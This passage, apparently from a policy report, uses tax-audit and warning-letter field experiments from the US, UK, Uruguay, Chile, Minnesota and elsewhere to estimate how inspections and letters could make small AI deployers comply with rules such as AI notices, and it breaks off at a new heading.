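An IRS visit cost $220, compared with $4 for a letter, and brought in $10,233 from the visited firm over the following year. But Boning and colleagues count only the year after contact, and they can't rule out that some firms paid earlier what they would have paid anyway.

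An AI authority should expect less from a friendly visit than the IRS did. The IRS could already see the missing deposits, and every employer understands that it must hand over tax deducted from wages. An official visiting the booking firm would have neither advantage.

### How long the effect lasts

The British study followed people for much longer than the Danish one. Between the tax years 1998/99 and 2008/09, the UK tax authority, HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), randomly chose more than 53,000 people who file their own tax returns to be audited, without telling them that the choice was random. Each audit began with a letter asking for documents. If the reply didn't satisfy the auditor, the auditor phoned and then visited. HMRC didn't have enough staff time to carry out about a third of the audits.

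Of those whose audits went ahead, 36 per cent owed more tax. The average audit raised £826 directly. Advani and colleagues estimate that over the next five years, the people audited also reported £1,230 more tax on average than comparable people HMRC hadn't selected. The effect was largest two years after the audited tax year and had nearly disappeared by the eighth. In the published version of the paper, Advani, Elming and Shaw (2023) attribute 60 to 65 per cent of an audit's total revenue to these later changes in reporting.

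Only people whose returns contained errors changed their behaviour, whether or not they received a penalty. Six years after its peak, the effect on reported pensions was still about 80 per cent of its highest level, while the effect on self-employment income and dividends had almost gone within three years.

Advani and colleagues use this pattern to work out why audits have a lasting effect. If an audit made people fear bigger penalties, they should report more income permanently. If it made them think another audit was more likely, the effect should fade at the same speed for every kind of income. Their explanation is that an audit shows the tax authority what someone really earns. Pension income is stable, so a sudden drop in the reported amount would look suspicious even years later, but a plumber's profits vary so much that the audited figure soon becomes little use for judging new reports.

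The study tested this by checking whether, among people with two kinds of income, the more volatile one slipped back faster. It did in eight of ten comparisons, which is suggestive but not decisive, since a result at least that strong would happen by chance about 5.5 per cent of the time.

American evidence is similar. DeBacker, Heim and colleagues (2015), in *Once Bitten, Twice Shy?*, studied random IRS audits from 2006 to 2009 and found that an audit raised reported taxable income by $1,109 a year, or 2.7 per cent. Reported wages rose by 0.45 per cent and stayed up, while reported self-employment income rose by 7.5 per cent but soon fell back. In the published version, DeBacker, Heim and colleagues (2018) add that people with volatile incomes quickly returned to their old habits and sophisticated taxpayers reacted less.

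All these studies measure reported income rather than actual income. HMRC audited too few people a second time for anyone to check whether their later returns were honest.

If the information explanation is right, some effects of inspecting an AI agent will last much longer than others. Once an inspector has found a booking agent and recorded its address, anyone in the office can open the chat window a year later and check whether the AI notice is still there. The address stays useful, as information about a pension does. Findings about how the agent treats customers can go out of date within weeks, like information about a plumber's profits, because the deployer may change the prompt, connect a new tool or switch models.

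### When audits backfire

In laboratory games, students often cheat more straight after an audit, apparently because they think a second one is unlikely to follow so soon. Economists call this the bomb-crater effect, after First World War soldiers who sheltered in fresh craters because they believed no shell would land in the same place twice. Advani and colleagues found no such effect among British taxpayers, even when they grouped them by the outcome of the audit.

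DeBacker, Heim and colleagues (2015), in *Legal Enforcement and Corporate Behavior*, found that American corporations became gradually more aggressive in reducing their tax for a few years after an audit, then pulled back sharply. Their explanation is that companies learn from an audit how the IRS works and how soon it is likely to return, and plan accordingly. This is easier for a company with a tax department than for a two-person developer.

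The evidence on auditing small operators by mail is worrying, although mail audits look like an obvious way for a regulator with few staff to save money. *Tax Audits and Their Effects on Tax Compliance* (Beer, Erard and colleagues, 2025) reports that the IRS conducted more than 80 per cent of its individual audits in person in the 1990s, but about 85 per cent by mail in 2023. An in-person audit costs $6,418 on average and a mail audit $564.

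The sample included about 380,000 self-employed taxpayers. More than 3,000 of them had a face-to-face audit of their 2014 return, and almost 14,000 had a postal audit. Taxpayers audited face to face before they had filed the next year's return reported 42 per cent more tax over the following two years. Those audited by post before then reported 3 per cent less in the first year and 6 per cent less in the second. But postal audits that began after the next return was filed raised reported tax by 26 per cent in the following year.

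Beer and colleagues can't explain why timing matters so much. Differences in the issues that early and late audits covered don't account for it. The IRS also didn't choose these people at random, so the comparison relies on reweighting the unaudited taxpayers to match the audited ones on more than 200 variables. The effect of early postal audits is small, about $71 and then $127, but it recurs in audits of returns from 2010 to 2013, and about half of all postal audits happen early.

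A survey finding in the paper may help to explain it. Among people whom the IRS had definitely audited, most of those who had met an auditor remembered the audit, but most of those audited by post said they had never been audited. About 40 per cent of recipients never answer the IRS's letters. A developer who gets an email from a market surveillance authority asking for a description of their agent may well treat it as another form to fill in, or as spam.

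*Does Enforcement Reduce Voluntary Tax Compliance?* (Lederman, 2018) reviewed the evidence and concluded that audits and similar tools do deter noncompliance in field studies. Some legal scholars argue that enforcement makes people less willing to pay their taxes. This could happen in principle, but large-scale studies of taxpayers mostly don't find it.

Researchers disagree more about how audits affect honest taxpayers. Beer and colleagues cite earlier research in which taxpayers reported less after an audit that found nothing wrong. Advani and colleagues found no change in that group, and neither did *The Deterrence Effect of Real-World Operational Tax Audits*, a study of targeted audits. None of these studies shows compliant taxpayers reporting more after an audit, so inspecting compliant firms does little beyond providing information.

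### Workplaces and factories

Tax studies measure the amounts taxpayers report on a form, but most of the harm that AI rules address lies in how an agent behaves. Randomised inspections in other fields are therefore worth examining.

Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012) compared workplaces that California's safety regulator had randomly chosen for inspection with similar ones that it could have picked but didn't. Workers at the inspected sites suffered fewer injuries afterwards, and the researchers found no sign that employers had cut jobs or gone out of business as a result. These firms seem to have become safer without shrinking, unlike the plants facing high fines in Watson's study. AI agents are harder to inspect, because their behaviour is less tangible and stable than a workshop hazard such as an unguarded saw.

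The result from India was much less encouraging. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) worked with an environmental regulator that carried out extra inspections at factories chosen at random. The factories received many more visits but polluted only slightly less. Duflo and colleagues thought this was because the regulator's staff already had a good idea of which plants were the worst and sent their ordinary inspections there. The random visits mostly went to plants whose breaches were too mild for the regulator to punish, so the owners had little reason to change.

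The two studies are compatible if the effect of an inspection depends on what happens afterwards. California's inspectors could order a fix on the spot and fine the employer. In India, an inspection that found a moderate violation usually had no consequences. AI authorities risk the same result as in India if checking thousands of agents leaves them no staff to follow up on what inspectors find.

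### Random or targeted, once or twice

The British finding that only people caught in error respond to an audit allows a rough comparison of random and targeted inspections. If the regulator in the running example inspected 300 of its 10,000 deployers at random, found breaches in 36 per cent of those inspections, as HMRC did, and got every one of those firms to comply, it would correct 108 deployers. If complaints and simple outside checks allowed it to find breaches in 70 per cent of its inspections, it would correct 210. Targeting would roughly double the direct effect, and the evidence from India suggests that the gain could be larger where a few firms cause most of the harm.

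Tax authorities also target most of their audits. During the British study period, a self-assessment taxpayer had a 2.8 per cent chance of a targeted audit in a given year and a 0.04 per cent chance of a random one, so only about one audit in seventy was random. HMRC kept some random audits to estimate how much evasion there is, to learn which features of a return predict it, and to ensure that every taxpayer faces some chance of an audit.

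An AI authority has a stronger case for random inspections than HMRC had, at least for its first years. HMRC could use millions of tax returns to target its audits. The market surveillance authority would rely on complaints, which miss problems customers can't see. It would make sense to spend perhaps a fifth of the inspections on a random sample, as the Danes did, and cut the share once the results show where violations are most common. The fifth is a judgement, and the studies don't provide a better number.

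The IRS experiment also bears on whether to contact firms again. One year after the visit, firms still paid $1,652 more a quarter, but this was less than half the initial gain, even though 19 per cent of them had received a second visit by then. Boning and colleagues can't separate the effect of the second visit from the lasting effect of the first. A second letter seems to have had little or no effect.

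Returning a year later to the 108 firms found in breach would use more than a third of that year's 300 inspections. For visible duties, one person could instead reopen all 108 chat windows in about seven weeks, at the pace assumed earlier for quick checks. Full return visits make sense mainly for firms whose agent did something seriously wrong, because only a new look at logs and test runs can show whether the deployer has fixed the problem. Firms that passed inspection can wait, since the evidence does not suggest that a repeat would improve their compliance.

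None of these designs measures the effect on firms that merely know inspections happen. If random audits make every taxpayer a little more careful, including the control group, comparing the groups does not capture that effect. The figure of 108 or 210 firms is therefore a lower bound, and nobody knows how much higher the true figure is.

### Reaching firms through the people who advise them

Even a well-targeted inspection programme reaches only a few per cent of deployers a year. The IRS experiment offers some evidence on how a visit to one business might also affect others.

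Paid tax preparers in the United States put their own identification number on every return they file. Boning and colleagues used these numbers to trace the other clients of the preparer who handled a visited firm's employment tax returns, on average 23 firms. These firms paid no more than expected for two quarters after the visit, but by the fourth quarter each was paying $243 more. The delay is consistent with the preparer hearing about the visit and mentioning it to other clients the next time they talk, which may be months later.

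Over the year, the preparer's other clients paid $12,258 more for every visit, or 1.2 times the $10,233 from the visited firm itself. The 95 per cent range for the $12,258 estimate is wide, from about $1,100 to $23,400. The 2018 draft, which used the logarithmic scale, had put the ratio at only 0.13. Boning and colleagues also tested links through postcodes, neighbouring addresses, corporate groups and the companies that employ preparers, but found a convincing gain in tax paid only among clients of the same individual preparer. When researchers test that many routes, one can look significant by luck, so the existence of the effect is more believable than its size.

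Visited firms shared a tax preparation company, but not necessarily an individual preparer, with an average of 98 other firms, and those firms paid no more tax after the visit. This matters to anyone hoping to use large agencies to spread the effects of enforcement. News of a visit seems to have spread between people who knew each other, rather than through the company. Letters also had no clear effect on firms that did not receive them.

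Almunia, Henning and colleagues (2025), in *Firm Networks and Tax Compliance*, studied sales in Uganda for which the buyer and seller had reported conflicting figures to the tax authority. Pairs that received letters corrected 23.8 per cent of the discrepancies, fourteen times the rate among pairs that received none. Sellers made most of the corrections, even when only the buyer had received a letter, so the buyers must have contacted them.

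Many small AI deployers rely on someone like a tax preparer. A salon owner who wants an agent will often hire a freelancer or local web agency that may have set up similar agents for twenty other shops. If all 10,000 deployers in the example used advisers with 24 clients each, there would be about 417 advisers, and 300 inspections a year, each at a different adviser's client, would reach 72 per cent of them. But inspecting one client would not make all of an adviser's other clients comply. In the IRS data, each linked firm's gain over the year was about 5 per cent of the visited firm's, so spillovers of that size would only roughly double the effect of an inspection programme.

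They could be larger for AI agents, because the adviser often controls the agent directly. A tax preparer can only urge a client to pay, but an agency that leaves the AI notice out of its template leaves it out for every customer, and can restore it for all of them in an afternoon. No one has tested this, and it applies only where the agency keeps control of the agents after delivery, which excludes a freelancer who built a salon's agent two years ago and no longer manages it.

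The IRS could trace the links between preparers and their clients because the preparer's number was already on the forms. A booking agent has no such number, so the authority would have to record the links itself. It could start by asking at each inspection who set the agent up and who else that person works for, which would add a minute.

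## Field experiments with warning letters

The IRS spent $4 per letter and $220 per visit, so for the price of 182 visits it could have written to 10,000 firms, the number of small deployers in the running example. If letters made the risk of inspection salient, meaning present in a firm's mind whatever the actual risk, an authority could get some of the benefit of inspections without carrying them out. The IRS letter brought no average gain in dollars, but other authorities have sent different letters to different kinds of people, and several of those mailings raised payments.

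### The Uruguayan letters

The mailing closest to the situation of small deployers took place in Uruguay in August 2015. Bérgolo, Ceni and colleagues (*Tax Audits as Scarecrows*, 2017) worked with the country's tax authority, whose letters reached 20,440 small and medium-sized firms, about three quarters of them with five employees or fewer. The letters concerned taxes in general, but most of what these firms owed was value added tax (VAT), which a firm pays on its sales after subtracting the tax it has paid to suppliers. Invoices left a paper trail that the authority could check only by auditing the firm. An audit was therefore a real threat to these firms, which it is not for an employee whose employer reports her wages.

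The owners of every firm received a letter by certified post. The comparison group's letter contained only routine information, and three other groups got the same letter with one extra paragraph in bold.

| Letter | What the extra paragraph contained | Letters delivered | Extra VAT paid, first year | Extra VAT paid, second year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | Nothing | 2,064 | Comparison group | Comparison group |
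| Audit statistics | The chance of an audit within three years and the usual penalty | 10,272 | 7.0% | About half as much |
| Evasion and audits | A warning that evading tax doubles the chance of an audit | 2,039 | 7.1% | About half as much |
| Public goods | The schools, police cars and doctors' hours that less evasion would pay for | 2,017 | 5.1% | 0.4% |

The percentages measure the effect of adding the extra paragraph to a letter, not the effect of receiving a letter. These figures come from a 2021 revision of the paper and replace the 6.3 per cent that Bérgolo and colleagues reported for audit statistics in 2019. In their 2023 article, they reach the same conclusion about how firms respond.

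Letters with audit statistics raised payments by 10.4 per cent in the first two months, but by the second year the effect was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. Firms also paid 8.6 per cent more in other taxes, so they had not simply moved their evasion elsewhere.

The letters removed about a fifth of evasion, which is still a large effect for a single letter. Firms paid an estimated 74 of every 100 pesos they owed, so a 7.0 per cent increase in payments recovers about 5 of the missing 26 pesos. Bérgolo and colleagues put the reduction at 27 per cent because they divided the 7.0 per cent increase by the 26 per cent evasion rate, but the first is a share of what firms pay and the second is a share of what they owe.

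### Probability neglect

For each of the authority's letters, the researchers drew a random sample of fifty similar firms and included the audit rate and average penalty from that sample. The figures were accurate, but similar firms received different ones by chance. The stated chance of an audit ranged from 2 to 25 per cent, and the stated penalty from 15 to 68 per cent of the evaded tax.

The Allingham–Sandmo model predicts that firms whose letters stated a higher chance of an audit would pay more tax. In the version Bérgolo and colleagues prefer, each extra percentage point raises payments by about 4.5 per cent. In the data, the estimated effect was −0.06 per cent, and the upper end of the 95 per cent confidence interval was only 0.41 per cent. The size of the stated penalty made no difference either.

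In a survey nine months later, firms whose letters had no information about audits estimated the chance of an audit within three years at 40.7 per cent on average, when the true figure was 11.7 per cent. Firms that had received the audit statistics estimated it at 35.2 per cent, so the letter had made them think an audit was less likely, but they still paid more tax.

The running example shows why this is odd. Suppose the typical deployer, who has €50,000 to lose and would spend €5,000 a year on compliance, overestimated the risk as much as the Uruguayan firms did. A 40.7 per cent chance over three years is about 16 per cent a year. Since an inspector finds a breach 70 per cent of the time, the deployer would expect to lose about €5,600 a year, and so would comply. At 35.2 per cent, the expected loss falls to about €4,700, so a deployer who did the sum would stop complying after reading the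 letter.

Psychologists and legal scholars call this pattern probability neglect, meaning that people react to the thought of a bad outcome but hardly at all to how likely it is. Bérgolo and colleagues explain it by fear, with audits deterring firms as a scarecrow deters birds. They also consider a simpler explanation, that firms act as if the risk were zero until something reminds them of it. They reject it because the effect of a reminder should fade quickly, and because a reminder of a 25 per cent risk should have more effect than a reminder of a 2 per cent risk. The second argument is stronger, because the effect did not differ between the two risks but did fade, though more slowly than a reminder's would.

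The survey evidence is weaker than the evidence from the stated figures. The comparison includes only 502 firms, and about 42 per cent of those without audit information answered exactly 50 per cent, which people often do when they have no idea. Without those answers, the average is still 34.1 per cent, about three times the true risk. A firm that has stopped evading may also reasonably expect fewer audits, so its answer could fall even if the letter had frightened it at first.

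### When the authority promises an audit

Kleven and colleagues seem to have found the opposite in Denmark, where letters promising a certain audit worked better than letters giving a 50 per cent chance of one.

The Danish and Uruguayan results are closer than they look. Bérgolo and colleagues estimate that raising the threatened chance of an audit from 50 to 100 per cent in Denmark increased reported income by 0.025 per cent. Those letters went only to employees, whose employers' reports had left little for any letter to change. There could also have been a small difference in Uruguay that the researchers could not detect.

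There is some evidence that firms respond to large differences in audit risk. The Uruguayan authority sent a separate set of letters to 4,048 firms it had already identified as high-risk, telling half that it would audit 25 per cent of their group and the other half that it would audit 50 per cent. The paper's estimate implies that the 50 per cent group paid about 5.4 per cent more VAT. If the difference in audit risk had no effect, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about one time in eight. Bérgolo and colleagues treat the gap as negligible, and it is very small compared with what the standard model predicts. But it is three quarters the size of the effect of the audit-statistics letter, so it would be rash to conclude that firms ignore large differences in risk as they ignore small ones. However, Bérgolo and colleagues also cite a German experiment on a local church tax in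 which letters giving audit probabilities of 10, 20 and 50 per cent had indistinguishable effects.

A guaranteed audit may also be a special case, because a taxpayer with a 50 per cent chance of being audited can still hope to avoid it. The safest reading is that it hardly matters whether an authority announces a 3 or a 10 per cent inspection rate, but a promise to check everyone may add to a letter's effect.

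### Minnesota, where some people reported less

In January 1995 Minnesota's revenue department told 1,724 taxpayers that it would closely examine the returns they were about to file and might look at earlier years if it found irregularities. It then began examining all of the returns.

Coleman (1996), in *The Minnesota Income Tax Compliance Experiment*, the department's own report, found that low- and middle-income taxpayers who got the letter paid $87 more state tax than a control group, or $41 more after he reweighted the sample to match the state's population. Most of the response came from people with opportunities to evade tax. Those with business or farm income who also paid tax in quarterly instalments paid $186 more, nearly 10 per cent, against $36 for everyone else. Blumenthal, Christian and Slemrod (2001), in *Taxpayer response to an increased probability of audit*, found no statistically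 significant effect among people without business or farm income.

Blumenthal and colleagues' study became famous for finding that the tax reported by high earners fell sharply compared with the control group. The drop was 17 per cent for those with little opportunity to evade and 35 per cent for those with more, according to The New Republic's *Does the Threat of an IRS Audit Affect Tax Returns?* In an earlier paper, *The Determinants of Income Tax Compliance*, Blumenthal, Christian and Slemrod (1998) suggested that wealthy taxpayers see an audit as a negotiation. An auditor won't find everything, and the final bill may depend on the figure the taxpayer started with, so someone who expects to bargain has a reason to report a low figure.

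Coleman interpreted the same mailing more cautiously. He estimated the average change among high earners at −$288, with a standard error of $2,482. The standard error was so large because a few people's incomes had swung widely from one year to the next. A test that ignores the size of those swings showed a modest negative effect. The group was also small, with only 582 people including controls. The letter probably led some high earners to report less, but the size of the fall is much less certain than the 35 per cent suggests.

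Few small deployers have a tax lawyer, but the bargaining idea could still apply to some of them. A letter announcing an inspection might lead a provider that wants to leave the AI Act's high-risk class to write a more aggressive risk assessment, expecting to reach a compromise.

Coleman also found that the audit letter's effect varied with people's tax history. Taxpayers whose previous return the department had corrected paid $508 more after the letter, while those who had paid a federal penalty the year before paid $408 less. He examined many subgroups, so some would show an effect by chance. The result for corrected taxpayers is more believable because it appeared again, at $278, in a larger group that got a different letter that contained no threat. An authority could infer that a letter may do more as a follow-up to an earlier correction than as a first contact. The penalty result has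 no such support, and Coleman called it puzzling.

The department offered another 3,448 taxpayers extra help instead of a threat, through a special phone line and a booklet. At most 14 per cent called, and on average the group paid no more tax. But among middle-income people with business income and quarterly payments, the error rate on returns was 4.2 per cent, against 7.5 per cent in the control group. This is one result among many, but it makes sense. Help can correct only mistakes, and many small deployers who lack an AI notice will have left it out by mistake.

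### People who had sent in nothing

The Uruguayan firms and the Minnesota taxpayers were already filing returns. A small deployer has told the market surveillance authority nothing, so it is more like someone who has never filed.

In *Ghostbusting in Detroit*, Meiselman (2018) tested letters on 7,142 residents whom the city suspected of owing income tax but not filing. The messages covered the penalty, the chance of punishment, the effort of filing and civic pride. The penalty message worked best. It warned that failing to file was a misdemeanour punishable by a $500 fine and 90 days in jail, and more than 10 per cent of recipients responded, over three times the rate for a basic letter, according to Financial Advisor's *How Detroit Deadbeats Taught Tax Collectors That Threats Really Work*.

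The ratio is impressive, but nearly nine in ten people did not respond to a letter that mentioned jail. Some may have moved away, and others may have owed nothing, since the city only suspected them of owing.

Austria's broadcasting fee also depends on people coming forward themselves. Households with a television or radio must register and pay more than €200 a year, but they can receive the programmes without paying. In *Testing Enforcement Strategies in the Field*, Fellner, Sausgruber and Traxler varied the text of letters to suspected evaders. Receiving any letter substantially increased compliance, and a threat that emphasized a high risk of detection increased it further. The registration duty resembles the one the AI Act will place on high-risk systems, and here too the authority already had the addresses.

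A letter can get people to file tax returns without threatening them. In *Reminders & Recidivism*, Guyton, Manoli and colleagues (2016) studied low-income people in the United States who had not filed although others had reported income for them. A single reminder raised the number who filed, but the effect did not last. Some filed because they were due a refund, which gives a reminder an advantage that a compliance letter lacks.

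The same fading occurred in most mailings that researchers followed for long enough. The Uruguayan gain halved in its second year, and a similar Chilean gain had mostly disappeared by the eighteenth month. By contrast, audits changed what British taxpayers reported for at least five years.

### Threats against moral appeals

Small firms may pay their taxes despite rare audits not only out of fear but also because they feel they ought to, a motive known as tax morale. Bérgolo and colleagues cite a 2014 paper by Luttmer and Singhal for this view. If morale explains a lot of compliance, an authority might raise compliance by appealing to conscience. That would suit AI rules well, since a salon owner may care more about not deceiving her customers than about Article 50.

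In experiments that compare moral appeals with threats, the threats have mostly worked better. In Detroit the penalty message beat the appeal to civic pride. In Austria neither a moral appeal nor information about other people's behaviour worked better than a plain letter overall, although the information had some effect where people believed evasion was common. In Uruguay the public-goods paragraph did almost as well as the audit statistics in the first year, with a gap of 1.9 percentage points that is well within the margin of error, but the paragraph had no effect in the second year. Bérgolo and colleagues list three studies in which moral messages worked and six in which they did not. They found their results closest to those from Norway, where a moral message also worked for a year and then stopped.

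The Minnesota experiment shows how hard it can be to judge whether a letter worked. About 20,000 taxpayers received a letter about the schools and hospitals that taxes pay for, and it had no effect. Another 20,000 received a letter saying that most people pay what they owe and few cheat. Coleman judged that this second letter had a modest positive effect. In the simplest comparison, though, average tax in that group rose by $7.90 less than in the control group, a difference that is not statistically significant. The evidence for a positive effect comes from a rank test that just misses the usual significance threshold and from a subgroup that a computer search picked out. Bérgolo and colleagues count Minnesota among the failures.

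Morale may still matter despite these results. People who pay their taxes out of duty are already paying, so a moral letter can only move those whom duty has not yet moved. Any letter from a tax office also carries some threat, as Coleman noted about his own. AI rules may differ because they are new. Some deployers without an AI notice would presumably add one out of decency if they knew the law required it. For them the useful part of the letter is the information, and an appeal to conscience can be included at no extra expense.

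### Writing to small AI deployers

If the 10,000 small deployers in the running example break the rules as often as the taxpayers in the British random audits, 3,600 of them are in breach. Suppose the authority writes to all 10,000, a fifth of the letters never arrive, and the rest end a fifth of the breaches they reach, as in Uruguay. About 580 firms would then come into compliance, or about 360 at the Detroit response rate of one in ten. Both figures are higher than the estimates for 300 inspections, which were 108 firms with random selection and 210 with good targeting. At IRS prices, the mailing would cost $40,000.

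The calculation assumes that the authority knows where to write. Uruguay had a tax register with owners' addresses, and the post office still returned 19.9 per cent of the main batch. A market surveillance authority could use the register of companies, but most companies don't run agents. If one in a hundred did, mailing every company would cost $400 for each deployer reached, nearly twice the price of an IRS visit, and 99 out of every 100 recipients would get a letter about a duty that did not apply to them. Letters therefore make it cheap to deal with deployers the authority has already found, but they don't solve the problem of finding them.

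Warning letters also rely on recipients already fearing enforcement. In the Uruguayan survey, firms audited in the previous three years put their chance of an audit at 63.9 per cent, and the rest put theirs at 38.1 per cent. The firms had been paying tax for fifteen years on average, and audits were part of business life. Few small deployers will have met an AI inspector or know anyone who has. A letter about AI inspections may have little effect on them, at least until the authority has carried out some and people have heard about them.

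An authority must be able to carry out the threats it makes. The Minnesota department examined the returns of everyone it had warned, and the Uruguayan tax authority committed to auditing at the rates it had announced. None of these experiments tested whether letters still work after many earlier ones led to nothing. With 300 full inspections a year, the AI authority could truthfully announce only that it inspects about 3 per cent of deployers. Judging by the Uruguayan experiment, announcing such a low rate would not make the letter less effective.

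For visible duties, the authority could go much further, because quick checks would let it look at every agent within the year. It could write to every deployer on its list, stating the rule, giving a sentence that satisfies it, and saying that it will check the deployer's agent before September. As in Minnesota and Denmark, deployers would be told that a check was certain, and the authority could follow through. The letter would reach both deployers who had never heard of the rule and those who had been hoping nobody would look. Its effect would also fade less than that of a tax letter, because a firm decides how much tax to report every month or year, whereas an AI notice in a template stays there until someone removes it.

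The authority can't promise to check every deployer's logs and risk assessments, or how every agent treats customers over time. A letter about those duties would have to rely on fear alone, and its effect would probably shrink within a year or two, while the duty to keep logs would still apply.

Fear can also do harm, because if people react to the thought of an inspection and not to its likelihood, some will overreact. Bérgolo and colleagues warn that the anxiety a tax authority causes could outweigh the revenue it gains. A frightened salon owner might switch off a lawful AI booking agent, and the authority would record no breach and count her as a success. Including the model sentence and a phone number would reduce that risk, and the Minnesota results suggest that some firms would make fewer mistakes.

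An AI authority can test how far the tax results carry over by randomly choosing which firms get its first letters. If 64 per cent of deployers already comply and a letter raises that to 70 per cent, roughly the gain implied by the 580 firms above, the authority would need about 960 firms with a letter and 960 without to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. The 1,920 quick checks would take two or three inspectors a year, and the firms without a letter could get theirs as soon as the checks were done.

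## Experiments and reforms that use reports from third parties

Audits and warning letters try to change what taxpayers choose to declare, but people have little choice about much of their income because an employer or bank has already reported it to the tax authority. AI authorities receive almost no such reports today. Whether they should seek them depends on whether reporting causes compliance or is only correlated with it, and on how often reporting fails.

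### Misreporting by type of income

The IRS sorts Americans' income into four groups by how much of it third parties report. The shares in the table come from the IRS's *Estimation of the Underreporting Tax Gap for Tax Years 2014–2016* (2022), and the lost-tax figures come from its *Tax Gap Projections for Tax Year 2022* (2024).

| What third parties do | Main kinds of income | Share misreported, 2014–2016 | Tax lost, 2022 |
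|---|---|---|---|
| Report it and withhold tax | Wages | 1% | $9 billion |
| Report most of it | Pensions, interest, dividends | 6% | $22 billion |
| Report some of it | Partnership profits, capital gains | 15% | $71 billion |
| Report little or none | Sole proprietors' profits, rents, farm income | 55% | $179 billion |

The 55 per cent figure is a rough estimate. The IRS based it on random samples of about 14,000 returns a year for 2014 and 2015. Auditors also miss some unreported income. In a 1976 study, IRS auditors worked without the forms that employers and banks send in, and the IRS later compared their findings with the forms. For every dollar of unreported income the auditors had found, they had missed another $2.28.

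The IRS therefore adds an estimate of what its auditors miss. For 2001 returns, it multiplied the hidden business income that auditors found on owners' returns by about 3.3. If that ratio still held, auditors would have found only about $16 of the $55 missing from every $100, and the rest would come from the adjustment. The $16 alone is still many times the figure for wages.

Business owners may also be less honest than wage earners, but the Danish audits found a similar pattern among the self-employed alone when comparing income that third parties reported with income that they did not.

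Withholding seems to add less to honest reporting than the table suggests. People misreported about 4 per cent of their interest, dividends and pensions, but 13 per cent of their taxable Social Security benefits, where the rules on how much is taxable are complicated. The misreporting rate for wages was therefore only about three percentage points lower than the rate for the simplest kinds of reported income.

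Withholding probably does more to make people pay. For 2022, the IRS (2024) projects that taxpayers declared $94 billion in tax on time but didn't pay it on time. Workers are much less likely to pay late if their employers have already handed over the money. But employers can fail to pass it on, as the firms in the IRS visit experiment had done.

In its latest figures, for 2022, the IRS projects that taxpayers failed to pay $696 billion on time, about 15 per cent of what they owed. It expects eventually to collect $90 billion of this, leaving $606 billion unpaid. These projections can't show whether taxpayers have become more honest since earlier audits, because for the largest components the IRS assumes that people comply as they did then (IRS, *Tax Gap Projections Methodology*, 2024). The update for 2023 was due in autumn 2025 but is late (Johnson, *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Estimates Could Obscure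 Policy And Staffing Impacts*). EconoTimes still gave the 2022 number in mid-November 2026 (*Delayed IRS Tax Gap Update Leaves $606 Billion Estimate as Latest*).

### How buyers' receipts leave a trail

VAT makes business customers third-party reporters. In Chile, where the rate is 19 per cent, suppose a mill sells a bakery flour for 100,000 pesos plus 19,000 pesos of VAT. The mill would save 19,000 pesos by leaving the sale out of its books. But the bakery can subtract those 19,000 pesos from its own VAT bill if it has a receipt, so it will insist on one. If the two agreed to hide the sale, the bakery would lose exactly what the mill gained, so together they would be no better off.

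The bakery's purchase records then include the mill's sale, and an auditor can compare them with the mill's sales records. But a passer-by who buys a loaf can't deduct VAT and has no use for a receipt, so the bakery can leave out that sale because no other business records it. Similarly, a salon's customer gains nothing by keeping proof that a booking agent never told her it was an AI.

The paper trail has two further weaknesses. Most Chilean firms didn't send their purchase books to the tax authority, which could see them only by auditing the firm. Collusion can also spread up the supply chain from the final sale. A bakery that hides half its bread sales has less need to claim all its flour purchases, and would look suspicious if it did. It may therefore let the mill leave some flour sales unreported, and the mill then has less need for receipts from the farmer.

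Between 1990 and the early 2010s, the number of countries with a VAT rose from 47 to more than 140, partly because governments believed it was self-enforcing. Hardly anyone had tested this until Pomeranz ran two experiments with the Chilean tax authority, reported in *No Taxation without Information* (2015).

### Letters to Chilean firms

The first experiment covered 445,734 firms, nearly all of them small. Starting in December 2008, the authority sent letters to 102,031 randomly chosen firms, telling them that it had selected them for analysis and might audit them if it found irregularities. It sent 18,579 firms a letter about Chile's high level of tax compliance and 18,519 a letter about new features on its website. The other 306,605 received no letter.

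The audit letter raised the median firm's declared VAT by about 12 per cent at first, and by 7.6 per cent on average over four months. For a typical firm this was only about $2.65 a month. The effect had disappeared after about 15 months. The website letter had no detectable effect and the compliance letter had almost none, so firms were reacting to the threat of an audit rather than to receiving a letter.

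Pomeranz used the letters to infer how much firms were already evading on each kind of sale, which she couldn't observe directly. An auditor catches evasion more easily where a second firm has recorded the same transaction. If firms evaded equally on all their sales, the threat of an audit should have changed their reporting most on sales to other businesses. If they responded less on those sales, they probably had little evasion there to correct.

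Pomeranz looked at 133,156 firms that sold both to businesses and to consumers. The letter raised the share of firms declaring more consumer sales than in the same month a year earlier. That share rose by 1.33 percentage points, while the equivalent share for sales to other businesses rose by 0.12 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. The letter also had no detectable effect on declared purchases, which other firms' books also record. Because the comparison is within the same firms, differences in size or honesty between shops and wholesalers can't explain these results.

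Firms might still have read the letter as a warning about consumer sales in particular. Pomeranz saw no sign of this when she interviewed almost 100 firm representatives before the mailing, but she couldn't test it directly. Smaller firms also reacted more strongly than larger ones. In her preferred estimate, almost two-thirds of that difference comes from small firms selling more to consumers, though she warns against relying on the exact share.

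### Audit announcements in Chile

For the second experiment, the authority picked 5,600 very small, mostly rural firms that it suspected of evasion. On average, their declared sales were only about two-thirds of their declared purchases, and many had reported such losses month after month without closing. The law gave these firms and their suppliers the same receipts and incentives as everyone else in Chile, but the authority still believed many of them were evading.

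In December 2008 the authority told a random half of the 5,600 firms that it would audit them between June and August 2009. About six months later it began to summon all of them, including those it hadn't warned. Because of delays and then a very large earthquake, it audited only 1,527. Auditors used those firms' books to list the 2,829 firms they had traded with in the three months before the announcement. Pomeranz could then compare the trading partners of warned firms with those of unwarned ones.

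Suppliers of warned firms became 4.28 percentage points more likely to declare more VAT than a year earlier, on a base of about 52 per cent. The warned firms' customers showed no such change. If the news had simply spread fear, customers should have responded too. J-PAL's *The Role of the VAT for Tax Enforcement*, a summary by a research network that runs such trials, explains that firms expecting an audit probably began to demand receipts to prove their purchases, which forced suppliers to declare the sales. Each estimate has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so the contrast between suppliers and customers is clear but not overwhelming.

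The results of the two experiments are consistent if the probability of detection is the chance that an auditor checks a firm multiplied by the chance that the check reveals the breach. A second set of books raises the chance that a check reveals the breach. For a tiny farm in a remote area, the chance of a check was close to zero, so detection was unlikely however good the records were. The announcement raised the chance of a check, and the receipts then spread the effect to firms the authority hadn't contacted. Pomeranz concludes that calling VAT "self-enforcing" is misleading, since records work only alongside a credible threat that someone will check them.

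### Card sales and the line nobody reports

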